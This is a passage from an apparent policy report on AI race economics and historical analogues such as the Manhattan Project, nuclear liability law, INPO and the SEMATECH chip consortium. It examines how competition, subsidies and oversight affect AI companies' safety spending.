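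where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much a head start improves a laboratory's odds of commercial leadership, and π the prize for leadership as a share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 0.083, or 33 times as high.

The first term is larger than 0.0025 partly because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, which adds 0.005. The contest for leadership adds the other 0.075.

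Gan works out what these hurdles would mean for the length of the race and the chance of catastrophe:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
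| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the reward for arriving first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each laboratory first has to take into account all the danger it creates, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 per cent, and removing the reward then closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

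These percentages are less informative than they look. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the rivalry so that the model produces that share. He therefore attributes to rivalry any hurry that his other two causes do not explain. The comparisons between policies are more useful, though they rest on the same assumptions.

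A complete merger would set N to 1, which lowers the hurdle to its level under the common rule. This works only if no foreign laboratory is close behind, and the model does not include any foreign laboratories. The row with a 12-month limit better represents a country with a rival, and in that row even perfect coordination leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Government purchasing could also change the size of the prize. Gan does not discuss state contracts, but a large contract reserved for whichever company arrived first would raise the prize in his model. If the prize rose from half to three quarters of what the laboratories stand to gain, research would rise to 95 per cent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 81 per cent. If the prize fell to a quarter, for instance because the government spread its contracts among all the companies, the figures would be 8 per cent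 and 49 per cent.

More safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe less than one would expect, because laboratories respond by speeding up capability research. If every laboratory has to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, and the laboratories raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. A public institute that made safety research a quarter more productive would cut the chance to 66 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the laboratories kept to their old pace.

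Gan probably overstates this response, because the laboratories in his model earn nothing from customers during the race. They can therefore move computing power from customers to research without losing revenue, which a real company could not do. Still, the response is a form of crowding out that would not appear in a safety budget, because the company spends just as much on safety but offsets part of the benefit by going faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

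*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that having more companies increases the danger, but for a different reason. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

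When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that dropped out would lose any chance of the prize and would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests this as one reason some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions.

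Whether a subsidy makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of companies. Extra resources for each company always bring AGI forward. They can also make it safer when there are few companies, because each has enough for both speed and safety, but less safe when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A government that funds many companies to build a national industry would be doing the opposite.

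Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a state laboratory than would be expected from the 2013 model. They find that cautious public entry can help in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and make private competitors more careful, because companies slow down when a rival credibly commits to going slowly.

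Gan finds a weaker response. If one of his three laboratories cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one laboratory can make the others speed up. A state laboratory might therefore need to make a very believable promise of caution to have much effect.

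### When two companies slow down unaided

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down and let safety research catch up, even if no government made them.

Each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold, but once the more advanced company passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits could happen at any moment. A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises.

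In the simplest case, the risk is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. Both companies gain (1 − g) × (α − β) in extra profit growth by racing together instead of keeping to the threshold. If λ is lower than this gain, they cannot sustain a slowdown. A company that slows down while its rival races loses growth of (1 − g) × α. If λ is higher than this loss, it is worthwhile for a company to slow down even alone, so permanent racing by both is not stable. If λ is between the two values, either outcome is possible, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

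For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.3. If the safety threshold rises at half of full speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the companies race. At 0.8 of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and the companies might race or slow down. At 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing is no longer stable. A government could help by funding safety research that every company can use, because companies lose less by staying within the threshold when safety progress is faster.

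This appears to contradict Gan's model, in which laboratories speed up when safety research improves. The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other, change speed and stay at a level with no risk. Gan's laboratories choose one pace for the whole race and always face some danger, so better safety knowledge can leave them less to gain from waiting. Public safety research also lowers the total danger in his model, but by less. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if the danger starts near zero and grows steadily above the threshold, even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

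Between the cutoffs, the government may help most by making each company confident that the other will slow down. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company can build a stronger model internally and its rival finds out only when the model is released months later. If the threshold rises at half of full speed and this delay is six months, a company that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, a slowdown lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

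Information makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model, where teams learn how close their competitors are but have no agreement to enforce. It makes the race safer in the later model because it shows whether a rival has broken an understanding that both companies would prefer to keep. Jensen and colleagues cite a third model, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a very competitive race where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. A government testing body would therefore do the most good if it reported on companies that had already agreed to some limit.

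The companies in this model slow down only because a disaster would end their profits. If a government promised to rescue a company after a disaster, or protected it from the resulting lawsuits, the company would have less to lose and more reason to race. A company might ask for such legal protection in return for joining a national programme.

### Customers and smaller accidents

Competition can also increase spending on safety if the buyers of AI bear the harm from its mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancellations. Such mistakes would damage the agencies' reputations, so the agencies pay for extra safety training or buy a safer model. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks,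 and the result would not easily extend to them, because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the buyer.

Competition makes the travel agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each wants lower costs than its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't arrange this because each negotiates separately.

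Who should receive a subsidy depends on whether the agencies are still doing safety work of their own. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety training in total and the provider's work supplies the equivalent of 60, so the agency adds 40. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 80, the agency adds only 20 and the total stays at 100. The public money has crowded out an equal amount of private effort, although the agencies have saved some money. A subsidy that makes the agencies' own safety training cheaper would raise the total they want above 100. Paying the provider increases the total only once its contribution exceeds the 100 units the agencies would have chosen anyway.

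If the government instead sets a legal minimum of 120 units, the agencies and the provider together have to supply 120 without public money. But Tsoy points out that a strict minimum lowers profits, so some businesses might stop using AI and the provider might leave the market. He also assumes perfect enforcement.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider when companies release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. Competition can make them release too early, to gain the advantage of being first, and this is more likely when their technologies are more alike. A national programme that supplied several companies with the same underlying model could therefore add to the pressure to release early. Competition can also make companies wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's mistakes. In that case a government could help by paying for a public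 trial and publishing the results.

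## The American nuclear programme and its contractors

A national programme can change companies a great deal through contracts, insurers and inspectors, which models of an AI race usually leave out. The American nuclear programme provides about four decades of evidence on all three. The government hired companies to build atomic bombs during the Second World War. From 1954 it encouraged them to build nuclear power stations, and for the next twenty years a single agency both promoted and regulated the industry.

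Politicians and analysts often use this history as a guide to AI, and several writers objected to that in 2026. Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the political economy of AI is different. He repeats a colleague's point that stopping the AI boom might cause a stock market crash, which winding down the bomb project would not have done. In an essay that Caixin (2026) published in Chinese, he adds that AI came from the private sector, out of the technology and business of search and advertising. With nuclear power, the state owned the technology first and let companies in later.

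Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison is useful for showing the danger of giving individuals enormous responsibility, as the heads of AI companies now have. But she also quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

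### DuPont at Hanford

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, drew many of its scientists from universities. Glenn Seaborg, a Berkeley chemist, led a group that worked out how to extract enough plutonium for a bomb (Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992). General Leslie Groves, the project's head, wanted DuPont, a chemical company that made explosives and nylon, to build and run the plutonium factories.

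DuPont hesitated because, according to OSTI's official history *DuPont Company*, a nuclear chain reaction went far beyond the company's experience and the project would take technical staff who were already scarce. DuPont's engineers reviewed the research for a week and concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. Groves told the company that the outcome of the war might depend on the project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Crawford Greenewalt, who became DuPont's technical director for the project, as saying that the president's assurance made it "a question of patriotic duty".

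The government paid DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont had refused a profit because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War. The government kept all the patents and covered any losses or liabilities. Groves recalls in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking*, that President Roosevelt personally approved making the government responsible for the unusual hazards. He adds that auditors objected to the one-dollar fee because DuPont had collected all of it before the contract ran out.

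Some of the project's scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious, even though its contract left it with little to lose from an accident.

The reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, were blocks of graphite crossed by channels that held uranium fuel and cooling water. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction continues only if enough neutrons remain after the water, metal and other materials absorb some. DuPont's engineers increased the number of fuel channels from about 1,500 to 2,004, just as the shielding blocks for the original design were ready to ship.

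Participants disagree about who deserves credit for enlarging the reactor. In *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), the DuPont chemist recalled that he and a colleague had recommended the larger reactor because they thought the smaller one would probably not reach full power. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) credits the head of the design team, Hood Worthington, with adding the one-third margin that chemical engineers normally used.

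Soon after the first reactor started in 1944, it began to shut down. The splitting uranium was producing xenon-135, which absorbed neutrons about 70 times as readily as any substance then known. The operators put fuel in the spare channels, and the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 channels in use. Babcock was certain that without the extra fuel they could not have made plutonium at the planned rate. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* also credits the foresight of DuPont's engineers with saving the reactor.

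The government paid for the extra channels, so DuPont's caution cost the company little. An AI company with a similar contract could afford to keep staff and computing power in reserve for faults nobody had predicted. But the channels protected the reactor's output, which DuPont had agreed to deliver, so they are weaker evidence of how much the company would have spent on protecting the public.

DuPont could also leave. It asked Groves to find a replacement in September 1945 and withdrew the next year, despite a plea from the secretary of war. It returned in 1950 to build a new set of reactors, after asking for full responsibility and a letter from President Truman confirming the reactors' importance. The fee was again one dollar, as Time reported in *How to Make a Buck*. DuPont still had nylon and its other chemicals to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business outside AI, so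 they would find it much harder to work for a state project without profit and then return to their previous business.

### What secrecy cost

Babcock's career also shows how compartmentalisation worked. In 1942 government scientists asked DuPont how to make heavy water, a rare form of water that can be used in reactors. Babcock suggested distilling ordinary water, because the equipment already existed, and the resulting plant made about 30 tons in roughly two years. He did not know what the heavy water was for, and nobody in his part of the company had mentioned uranium. He could solve the technical problem without knowing this, but he could not have judged whether the project was dangerous.

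Greenewalt told him about plutonium that November, then sent him back to work on nylon until the project needed him. DuPont put all its nuclear work in a separate division, partly for security.

People who moved between the groups helped overcome these barriers. At the project's Chicago laboratory, the physicist John Wheeler worried that waste from the reaction might absorb too many neutrons. He later worked with DuPont, and when the Hanford reactor failed, he quickly identified xenon as the cause. If a state AI project kept its safety researchers in separate groups, it would also need some people who could see the work of several teams.

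The secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas about AI would leak to rivals even under wartime security. If they did, a project that had left most of its safety work until just before it built a powerful system might have very little time to do it. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

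### One agency for promotion and safety

The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Manhattan Project in 1947 and kept using contractors. In 1952 it employed about 6,700 people, while its contractors employed about 135,000. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb, and private companies could do little with nuclear energy on their own.

In 1954, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept its weapons work, the new duties of encouraging a private nuclear power industry and protecting the public from it. The commission offered companies research in government laboratories, subsidies for their own research, and a seven-year waiver of the usual charge for borrowing nuclear fuel. The companies had to pay for building the power stations, and by August 1955 five had announced plans to do so.

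Some members of Congress found this too slow. A 1956 bill would have made the commission build six power stations itself, and the House of Representatives only narrowly rejected it. Walker, the official historian of the agency that now regulates nuclear power, writes that the threat of a larger state programme pushed the commission to show that private companies were making progress. The commission wrote its first safety rules under that pressure, and it wanted them to protect the public without discouraging investment.

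The commission did not have to apply the same licensing rules to its own weapons factories. Its head of regulation could advise on the safety of government reactors but had no authority over them. A government could make a similar exception for a state AI laboratory, and companies working there might then face weaker outside checks than before they joined.

### The liability cap

Electricity companies and reactor makers worried that a single accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for a reactor, more than for any previous hazard, but this was far too little. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the total at $560 million. If the damage exceeded that, victims would have to ask Congress for more.

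Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated for the commission that, in very unlikely circumstances, an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The $560 million would have paid for 8 per cent of the property damage. The commission and the industry had wanted unlimited cover, which some members of Congress refused to give. The staff director of a congressional committee suggested the government's $500 million, a rather arbitrary figure, as a compromise.

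The liability cap weakened companies' financial incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a $20 million safety system would reduce the chance of a $7 billion accident by half a percentage point over a reactor's life. The system would prevent an average of $35 million in damage, which is more than it would cost. But a company that could lose only the $100 million it had invested in its reactor would save an average of just $500,000, so it would probably buy the system only if a regulator required it.

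Even without the cap, most companies would not have borne full responsibility, because bankruptcy would have limited what they could lose. The Act did make more of them willing to build, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives as a benefit of the cap. Walker thinks the industry would have grown much more slowly, if at all, without government cover. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the Act also requires the government to protect its own nuclear contractors. This made the special protection DuPont had received the normal arrangement.

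AI companies have already built and sold powerful models without a comparable promise, so a government has less need to cap their liability to persuade them to invest. A cap would still weaken their incentives in the same way. The case for government cover would be stronger if the state had asked a company to do something unusually dangerous, such as testing whether a model could help design a biological weapon.

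Liability also gave the commission a reason to hide information. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven to update its accident study before Congress considered extending the Act. The new estimates were much worse, partly because reactors had become larger. An accident might contaminate between 10,000 and 100,000 square kilometres and cause $17 billion of damage. Publishing these estimates would help opponents of nuclear power, but a reassuring estimate would make the government's insurance look unnecessary.

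The commission admitted in a two-page letter to Congress that the damage could be "substantially more" than estimated in 1957, but gave no figures. One commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report that the study existed. Another, John Palfrey, had argued for publication. He pointed out that the commission was considering reactors near large cities because the risk was supposedly small, while insisting that the risk was too large for the companies to bear.

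Nobody knew how likely such an accident was. Consultants who studied 1,500 reactor-years of operation were 95 per cent certain that the annual chance was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor. Dividing 3 by the 1,500 reactor-years without a disaster gives about the same limit. They thought the real chance was much smaller but could not prove it from the data. With 100 reactors, a chance of 1 in 500 would mean a catastrophe every five years on average. A few years without an AI catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence that the annual risk was very low.

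### Who paid for safety research

By the mid-1960s, companies were designing reactors so large that a serious accident might break through the containment building. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Engineers increasingly relied on emergency cooling systems to pump in more water before the fuel melted.

The commission paid for much of the research on whether these systems would work. In 1967 it had 25 contractors working on more than 50 safety projects. The largest was a test reactor in Idaho in which researchers planned to cause a loss of cooling water. They first expected to run the main tests in 1971, but by early 1970 the date had slipped to late 1974. The causes of the delays included poor management by the contractor, a change in the project's aims, stricter quality standards and tight budgets.

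Reactor makers thought they already knew enough to build safely. They spent considerable sums designing and testing their own safety systems and shared the cost of some government projects, but they resisted paying for more. A staff member of the commission's advisory committee on safety noted that they thought the government should pay to answer the safety questions it had raised.

The evidence that this was crowding out is mixed. The commission cut its annual spending on the safety of ordinary reactors from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. If that spending had simply replaced private research, the companies would probably have filled at least part of the gap. Instead they declined to take over more of the work, and they had little commercial reason to do so because the commission was still issuing licences. The commission seems to have paid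 for research that the companies did not consider necessary, though they might have valued it more if they had always been responsible for it.

Part of the missing money went to safety research on the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The commission saw the breeder as the future of the industry and gave it priority when the overall budget was tight. The government's budget office also asked why safety research should keep growing when the commission was licensing reactors as safe. A public AI safety institute could face the same question if companies were already releasing models with its approval. It could also lose money to a more exciting programme in the same department.

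In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling with a nine-inch model of a reactor core. About 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy, since a real reactor's core was 12 feet long and the water had more routes to it, but the result contradicted the commission's expectations. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee showed that the metal tubes around the fuel could become brittle at lower temperatures than the companies claimed.

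The head of a task force asked for more work and learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the Idaho project would lose their jobs without extra funding. The commission tried to keep the results secret, even from Congress, but they leaked. It then rushed out temporary rules in June 1971, before the task force had finished.

### The cooling hearings and the end of the commission

The temporary rules did not satisfy the critics, and the commission held public hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972 to July 1973. Dan Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had challenged the rules, testified that he had expected to disagree with the government's researchers. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) records that he was surprised to find that many staff at Oak Ridge and the Idaho test station held views quite different from the commission's official position.

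Officials had made it hard for these doubts to reach the people who wrote the safety rules. Articles in *Science* alleged that the division responsible for developing reactors had forbidden safety researchers to speak directly to the commission's regulators. In 1973 the commission's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved the safety research to another division. That December the commission adopted stricter rules, which lowered the maximum temperature allowed for fuel tubes in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

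The hearings made public information that the commission had been reluctant to share. They worked partly because the government already had its own researchers and test results. AI companies hold most of the equivalent evidence, so a public hearing on a model's safety would achieve much less unless the government could demand the companies' internal tests and protect employees who disagreed with their managers.

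In 1975 the government split the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission became responsible for safety, while another agency took over research and development. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it did not prevent the serious accident at Three Mile Island four years later.

### The industry's own inspectors

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), says the accident revealed fundamental problems with equipment, procedures, training and attitudes to safety. The electricity companies founded INPO that year to inspect one another. They did so before the president's commission on the accident had published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of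 Commercial Nuclear Power*.

INPO inspects each power station with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The inspectors grade the station and report directly to the chief executive of the company that runs it. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry oversees INPO but also gave it the authority to pressure individual members.

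Companies obeyed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) even though membership is voluntary. Some members did challenge INPO in its first five years, according to a presentation hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Senior executives then reviewed the institute and gave it more authority. If a company ignores a problem, INPO can raise it with the company's board.

Insurance added to the pressure, because a poor grade from INPO can make a power station's insurance more expensive. Devanney, a blogger and critic of federal nuclear regulation, argues that a station outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He thinks the companies created INPO mainly because the Price-Anderson Act had made them one another's insurers.

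Congress had by then begun to replace the government's share of accident cover with payments from the industry. After a serious accident at one reactor, the owners of all the others must help to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* puts the maximum contribution at $158 million for each of 94 reactors. With $500 million of ordinary insurance, this provides about $15.4 billion, or $16.1 billion with a possible surcharge. The 2025 edition gives an annual limit of $24.7 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could have to pay $247 million a year for another company's accident.

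The payments were far smaller in 1979, so they alone are unlikely to explain INPO's creation. Companies also feared that another accident would damage the whole industry. A U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report stresses that the companies understood that one company's actions affected all of them.

The best evidence that INPO changed companies' behaviour is that following its advice cost some of them money. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut power stations or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems. World Nuclear News is an industry publication, but companies would have had little reason to accept these costs just to make INPO look effective.

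It is harder to tell how much safer INPO made the industry overall. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who speaks for INPO, describes 40 years of remarkable improvement but credits most of it to the companies' own teams. Federal regulation also became stricter after the accident. Every American operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with similar non-members. INPO's reports are confidential, which may make staff more candid but prevents the public from checking them.

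INPO worked alongside a government regulator that could shut power stations. When a presidential commission considered a similar institute for oil companies in 2010, its co-chairman said the institute would add to strong federal regulation, not replace it (Claims Journal, 2010). AI companies planning a standards body without government oversight are therefore copying only part of the arrangement. Outside auditors would not fully replace a regulator unless someone could act on their findings.

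Most electricity companies also served separate areas and did not compete for customers, so they could share safety information without helping a rival much. Frontier AI companies compete directly. A report on a model's faults could show rivals how the company built it, and its managers might be especially unwilling to admit an inspector from another company.

A government could still copy the insurance arrangement. If five AI companies each had to pay up to $10 billion towards a disaster caused by any one of them, each would have a strong financial reason to check the other four. But this would work only for companies that the government could force to pay. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that AI development is spread across the private sector in several countries, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from an openly released model. Some of the people who could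 cause a disaster would therefore be outside the scheme and beyond its inspectors' authority.

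## Defence research and the SEMATECH chip consortium

Nobody can know what DuPont or the reactor makers would have spent on research without the government. Economists partly address this problem by comparing many industries and companies that received different amounts of public research money at different times. Their studies count all research together, whether it makes a product cheaper, faster or safer, so only some of the results apply to AI safety.

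### How defence budgets help to isolate cause

Comparing subsidised industries with unsubsidised ones is misleading because governments choose which industries to fund. If they support declining industries, public money will seem to reduce private research, and if they support growing ones, it will seem to cause growth that would have happened anyway.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) deals with this by using defence budgets, which change mainly because of wars, elections and terrorist attacks. American defence research grew under President Reagan, shrank after the Cold War and grew again after September 2001. These changes had little to do with the research plans of, say, chemical companies.

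Even defence funding can depend on how an industry is doing, since a government might direct it to a struggling aircraft maker. Moretti and colleagues therefore predict how much each industry would receive without such political decisions. They multiply a country's total defence research budget by the industry's typical share, taken from American and French data. Suppose aerospace typically gets 40 per cent and textiles 1 per cent. If the budget rises by $1 billion, the predicted funding rises by $400 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles. They use only the changes in public funding that this prediction explains, and look at how much companies in the industry spent on research the following year.

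Their main data cover 26 industries in 26 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1987 to 2009. Public money here means state funding for research done by companies, not by government laboratories or universities. Private money means only what the companies pay for themselves.

On average, 10 per cent more public research funding led to 5 to 6 per cent more private research spending. Because the public and private totals differ in size, these percentages don't show how much private spending each public dollar added. American aerospace companies received about $3.0 billion for defence research in 2002 and spent $5.3 billion of their own. By this estimate, they would have spent $1.9 billion less without the defence money, so each public dollar led to about 64 cents of additional private spending.

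The economists suggest three reasons for crowding in. Public money can pay for a laboratory that a company then uses for other projects, it can help a company that has trouble borrowing, and the research it funds can make research more productive at other companies in the industry.

Companies might also spend more on research because they expect to sell more weapons. Moretti and colleagues tested this and found that military purchases and pay, excluding research, did not predict private research. Purchases may still matter in some cases. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of about 20 years of studies, describes American evidence that moving one dollar of federal purchases from low-technology to high-technology industries raised private research spending by 21 cents.

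The results for individual companies are weaker. In data on about 12,500 French companies between 1980 and 2015, 10 per cent more public money brought 1.2 per cent more private money, or €0.85 for each public euro. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.5 per cent, so the true effect could be zero. *Additionality or crowding out* (2016), another study of French companies, found that public money either added nothing to private research or replaced some of it, and that it replaced more when subsidies were medium to high.

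When one country's government spent more on research in an industry, companies in that industry in other countries usually spent more on research too, especially if the countries had similar technology. If AI follows this pattern, a national programme meant to outpace foreign developers could also speed up their work.

### SEMATECH and its members

Unlike the OECD industries, fourteen American chip companies appear to have cut their own research after joining SEMATECH, a publicly funded research consortium. The industry and the government set it up in 1987 to improve how American companies manufactured chips. Japanese producers had been taking market share from those companies throughout the early 1980s, and the Pentagon worried about depending on foreign chips. SEMATECH's members included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola, Texas Instruments, Hewlett-Packard and Advanced Micro Devices.

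According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), the Defense Department paid up to $100 million a year towards SEMATECH, just under half of its budget. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also supplied about 220 of the 400 technical staff, who spent 6 to 30 months at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas. The consortium did not design or sell chips, and members could do whatever research they liked outside it.

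Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American semiconductor companies between 1970 and 1993. Members' research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales after SEMATECH began, while other companies' spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. The economists estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales, after allowing for company age, lasting differences between companies and industry-wide changes from year to year.

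The middle estimate was a cut in R&D spending equal to 1.4 per cent of sales. Members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products in 1991, so they apparently cut R&D by about $300 million a year, even after counting their payments to SEMATECH. That was about three times the $100 million a year the government was spending on the programme.

The comparison is limited because the sample included only six of the 14 members and companies had chosen whether to join. It also measured members only against non-members. If SEMATECH led non-members to spend more on research, for instance because they feared falling behind, members would seem to have cut their research even if they had not.

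### Less duplication or less effort

A company can spend less on research and still learn as much. Suppose 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same new machine. If a consortium tests it once and shares the results, total spending falls from $140 million to $10 million and all 14 companies still have the results. If 13 of the companies simply stop testing, total spending falls by the same amount, but only one company has the results.

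Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agreed to do more of the research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals because the benefits spread to other companies. Their total research spending should rise, though by no more than 1 per cent of sales, and their productivity should later grow faster than other companies'. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stopped duplicating one another's research. Their spending should fall, their profits should immediately rise by the same amount, and their productivity growth should not change.

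The fall in spending fits the sharing hypothesis. Members' profits also rose relative to other companies', by about 5 to 7 per cent of sales. This was several times what members had saved on research, so most of the increase must have had another cause. The productivity figures varied too much to be useful.

That last failure matters most for judging whether members kept up their research effort. A company that did less research would also have lower costs and higher profits for a while, and the damage would appear only later, in slower productivity growth. The best evidence that members kept up their effort is a small poll, to which five of the 14 companies replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said they could spend less because their research had become more efficient.

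In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran Irwin and Klenow's analysis and found serious errors. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, and an estimate they published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points came out at 0.01. A version that gave more weight to larger companies still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies in the sample were not directly involved in making chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five years of data, but the estimates remained imprecise and changed with the method. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but that they could not tell from this what kind of work SEMATECH did or whether it justified a subsidy.

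They also pointed out that sharing can increase private research. For example, suppose two companies each need the same $60 million of groundwork before starting a $40 million project that would earn $90 million. Alone, each would spend $100 million to earn $90 million, so neither starts. If they split the groundwork, each spends $70 million and makes a profit, and total research spending rises from nothing to $140 million.

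After federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, its members kept paying for it and contributed more than before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain evidence about the consortium, because it shows that many members thought the work was worth the money. It also suggests that a government can sometimes start a shared programme and then leave it to the companies, although the members might have set one up without the subsidy.

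### What reviews of many studies find

SEMATECH is unusual, because most studies of research subsidies find some crowding in, and hardly any find that public money replaces private money completely. Fornaro's review reaches a favourable conclusion about subsidies. *The impact of government support on firm R&D investments*, by Correa, Andres and Borja-Vega, combined 37 studies published between 2004 and 2011 and also reached a favourable conclusion. An earlier survey that Fornaro summarises reported crowding in for about 60 per cent of studies. Another found that older studies tended to report less favourable results than recent ones.

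Journals may be more willing to publish studies that find an effect, which would make subsidies look more effective than they are. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016) analysed 52 studies and corrected for this bias. After the correction, it found no sign that subsidies crowd out private research spending, but no substantial increase in that spending either. On that evidence, a company that receives $10 million for research will typically do about $10 million more research and keep its own research budget about the same.

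Individual companies can differ widely from these averages. *Crowding in or crowding out?* (Bajgar and Srholec, 2025) compares companies that narrowly won a subsidy from a Czech programme with those that narrowly missed one. This is a good test because companies on either side of the cut-off should be very similar. The effects differed strongly between small and large companies, and the clear evidence of crowding in came from small and medium-sized ones.

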